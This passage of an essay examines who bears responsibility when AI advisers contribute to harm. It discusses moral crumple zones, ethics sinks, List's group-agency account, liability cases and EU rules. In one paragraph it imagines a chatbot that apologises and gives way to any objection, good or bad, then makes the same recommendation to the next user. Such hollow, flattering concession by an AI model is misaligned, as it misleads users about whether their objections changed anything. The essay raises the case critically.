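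Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

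The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

The operators had made a serious mistake, but Elish explains why it was easy to make. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the tank that mattered, so they had to rely on the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Other people had decided what the instruments would measure. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

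Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

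Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also found that Uber had a poor safety culture and had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Having limited control reduces a person's blame but does not necessarily remove it. Investigators should not stop once they find an error by the person at the controls.

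AI advisers can easily create moral crumple zones, because a person always makes the final decision. Suppose a benefits official receives 200 recommendations a day. Spending two minutes on each takes six hours and forty minutes, so she has the authority to reject any of them but no time to read the files. If she wrongly stops someone's payments, her approval will be on record, but the fact that her managers had made careful approval impossible probably won't be.

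A driver whose assistant is usually wrong is in much the same position as a radiologist who dismisses one true alert among many false ones. The car's log will record that the assistant warned him two seconds before the crash and that he didn't brake.

### Blaming the machine

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the opposite mistake, called an *ethics sink*. People treat something as a moral agent when it isn't one, and so fail to notice that no person is answering for the decision. If an office tells a claimant that "the system decided" to stop her payments, it sounds as if somebody has accepted responsibility, and she may never ask who chose the system, who set its threshold or who could reverse the decision.

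Schmitz and Bryson think this can happen because people mistake switching off or altering a system for punishing it, or because a system's humanlike manner makes them think it can be responsible. A company can produce that manner on purpose, so the two don't want governments to decide who is responsible based on how a product comes across.

They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions and are not inevitable when AI is used. Public bodies can avoid them by keeping a clear line of accountable humans for every decision, by making sure staff can verify that a system works, and by using AI only where it doesn't undermine the body's legitimacy or long-term stability. The people in that line need real discretion as well as something to lose, unlike people in a moral crumple zone, who have plenty to lose but little discretion.

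Schmitz and Bryson are too optimistic about verification. They claim that officials can always evaluate how well a system works without understanding its mechanism, because its inputs and outputs are readable. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents, which an official can check by reading both. But if a system estimates a claimant's risk of fraud at 70%, nobody can tell from that one case whether the number is right. To check it, the office would have to find out how many of the people who scored 70% had committed fraud, and it can't do that if it only investigates people with high scores. Someone above the official has to organise the checking, so it would be unfair to blame her alone for a bad score.

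Moral crumple zones and ethics sinks can both protect the people who designed the system, bought it and decided how staff would use it. Blaming the operator or the machine draws attention away from those people.

### Could an AI system answer for itself?

People hold companies responsible even though companies, like AI systems, aren't human. The philosopher Christian List builds on this comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap.

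On his account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs to judge its options, and controls which option it chooses. He thinks some companies meet these conditions through procedures such as ethics committees. People can object to what a company is doing, and the company can give reasons or change course. He doesn't infer that something is responsible just because it would be convenient if it were, so a hurricane that destroys a town doesn't become responsible when nobody is to blame.

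List sees no reason why an electronic system could never meet the same conditions, though he didn't think any existing system did. He also argues that human responsibility won't always cover everything a system does. People are responsible for a system to the extent that they operate it, authorise its use or design it. But parents shape their children too, and they aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

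Chatbots have made his conditions harder to apply. A chatbot can defend a recommendation, answer a moral objection and apologise, which looks like the exchange of reasons he has in mind. To find out whether it judges and acts on its judgement, we would have to check whether a good objection changes what it recommends in similar cases later, and whether it resists a bad one. A chatbot that apologises and gives in to good and bad objections alike, but then makes the same recommendation to the next user, doesn't meet his condition.

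List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if the system is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic but society still wants the system, he suggests *strict liability*, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible.

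### What would punishing an AI system achieve?

Sanctions serve several purposes. They compensate victims, discourage people from doing the same thing again and express condemnation.

A fine could compensate the van's owner only if the assistant had money. A law could require a fund for each system, but the manufacturer or the car's owner would have to pay into it. If the fund held €100,000 and a crash cost €2 million, the victims would lose €1.9 million unless they could also sue the people behind the system. Without that right, the fund would mainly protect the manufacturer. List's proposal avoids this problem if regulators require enough insurance, but insurance works just as well when the manufacturer is liable.

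It is more doubtful that punishment could deter an AI system. Schmitz and Bryson argue that punishment works on people because they have lasting aversions, such as to prison or losing their jobs, that nobody can simply remove. Engineers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they can also stop it from responding or delete its memory of them. Deleting or retraining a faulty version may well prevent further crashes, but that is a repair, like replacing a faulty brake, rather than a punishment.

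Schmitz and Bryson go too far when they say that no digital system could ever rationally be a legal agent. Companies can also change quickly, by restructuring, changing their names or moving their assets to avoid a penalty. Lawmakers have responded by restricting such changes rather than by abolishing companies. A law could similarly forbid anyone to alter an AI system while a case was pending, but it would work by threatening the people who might alter the system.

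The comparison with companies is weakest on sanctions. A fine affects a company because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. List argues that it doesn't matter whether a company's ability to respond to reasons comes from its human members, as long as the company has it. That may be right about responding to reasons, but human members matter for sanctions, and an AI system has none to feel the loss. If penalising an AI system affects anyone, it affects the owner or the developer, whom a court could have penalised directly.

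Blaming the assistant would probably not satisfy the victims. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes John Danaher's view that robots can cause harm but aren't suitable targets for blame, because they lack the necessary mental capacities and sensitivity to moral reasons. A victim might still feel better after watching the manufacturer destroy the assistant's computer, but she might then stop asking why the manufacturer sold the assistant.

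### How the law classifies an AI adviser

Courts and legislatures have mostly made a person or company answer for what an AI system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

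This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. But it shows that a court can treat an answer as a company's own statement even if nobody at the company wrote or checked it.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the hiring platform that Workday supplies to employers, and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to do its own sorting. In May 2025, she allowed older applicants to be notified and join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools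 had discriminated.

"Agent" here has its legal meaning, someone authorised to act for somebody else, rather than its meaning in philosophy or computer science. The alleged agent was Workday, a company, not its software, so Mobley didn't have to show that an algorithm has goals or intentions.

A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses Matthias's argument almost directly. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The law doesn't make everyone in the supply chain liable, though, because defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others were partly at fault.

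The European Union has taken another route with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older rules continue to cover earlier ones.

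Under these rules, the lift manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by showing that the lift had changed its own settings. But the executive would still get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also offers little guidance on who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the idea that new liability rules alone will solve the problem.

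The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anything goes wrong, including human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Proposals to make AI systems legal persons have met more resistance. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. By 2020, the Parliament had concluded that AI systems don't need legal personality. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood.

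Legal personality doesn't require sentience, however, since companies have it. As List explains, companies have some rights because they couldn't do their work without owning property and making contracts. Someone could argue for legal personality for AI systems on the same practical grounds, but they would have to show that the systems need to own property themselves and that a company couldn't own it for them. It is hard to see why a car assistant would need to own property.

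### What each party has to know and control

Strict liability can be fair even if the person who pays did nothing wrong, because a manufacturer profits from its product and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. Blame and penalties are fair only if people had enough knowledge and control to act differently. For an advised decision, this means roughly the following:

| Party | Must be able to know | Must be able to control |
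|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the system errs, in which conditions, and what users report after its release | Design, testing, warnings, updates and withdrawal |
| Organisation that uses the system | How it performs on the organisation's own cases and how staff really use it | Whether to use it, for what, and how much time staff have to check it |
| Person who decides | What the advice is about, when it is unreliable and what information it leaves out | Whether to follow it, with time to think and no penalty for reasonable disagreement |
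| Court, inspector or regulator | What the system recommended, what the person saw and what they did | Access to records and power to order changes |

Records matter because people can't explain a decision that they can't reconstruct. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a system's sensor data and relevant internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. If the system advises a person, the box should also record what the person saw and how long they had to respond. Otherwise investigators might have to guess why the person followed the advice.

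Accountability is better judged by what people could have known than by what they did know. A developer that never tests its assistant in snow can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know the assistant failed there, because it could have found out.

Suppose a taxi firm fits its cars with an assistant that often mistakes blowing snow for an obstacle. One of its drivers brakes hard on a false warning, and a motorcyclist behind him is injured. Who is to blame depends on what each party knew and did, even if the assistant gives the same warning in every case. If the developer knew about the problem and left it out of the manual, the developer deserves most of the blame. If the developer told the firm, but the firm didn't tell its drivers and disciplined those who ignored warnings, the firm deserves most of it. If the driver knew about the problem, could see that the road was clear and was free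 to ignore the assistant, he deserves much of it.

Perhaps everyone took reasonable care and the motorcyclist was unlucky. In that case nobody deserves blame, but she still has medical bills. The developer should still have to explain the false warning, because it has the data to find out what happened and can stop the assistant from giving another one.
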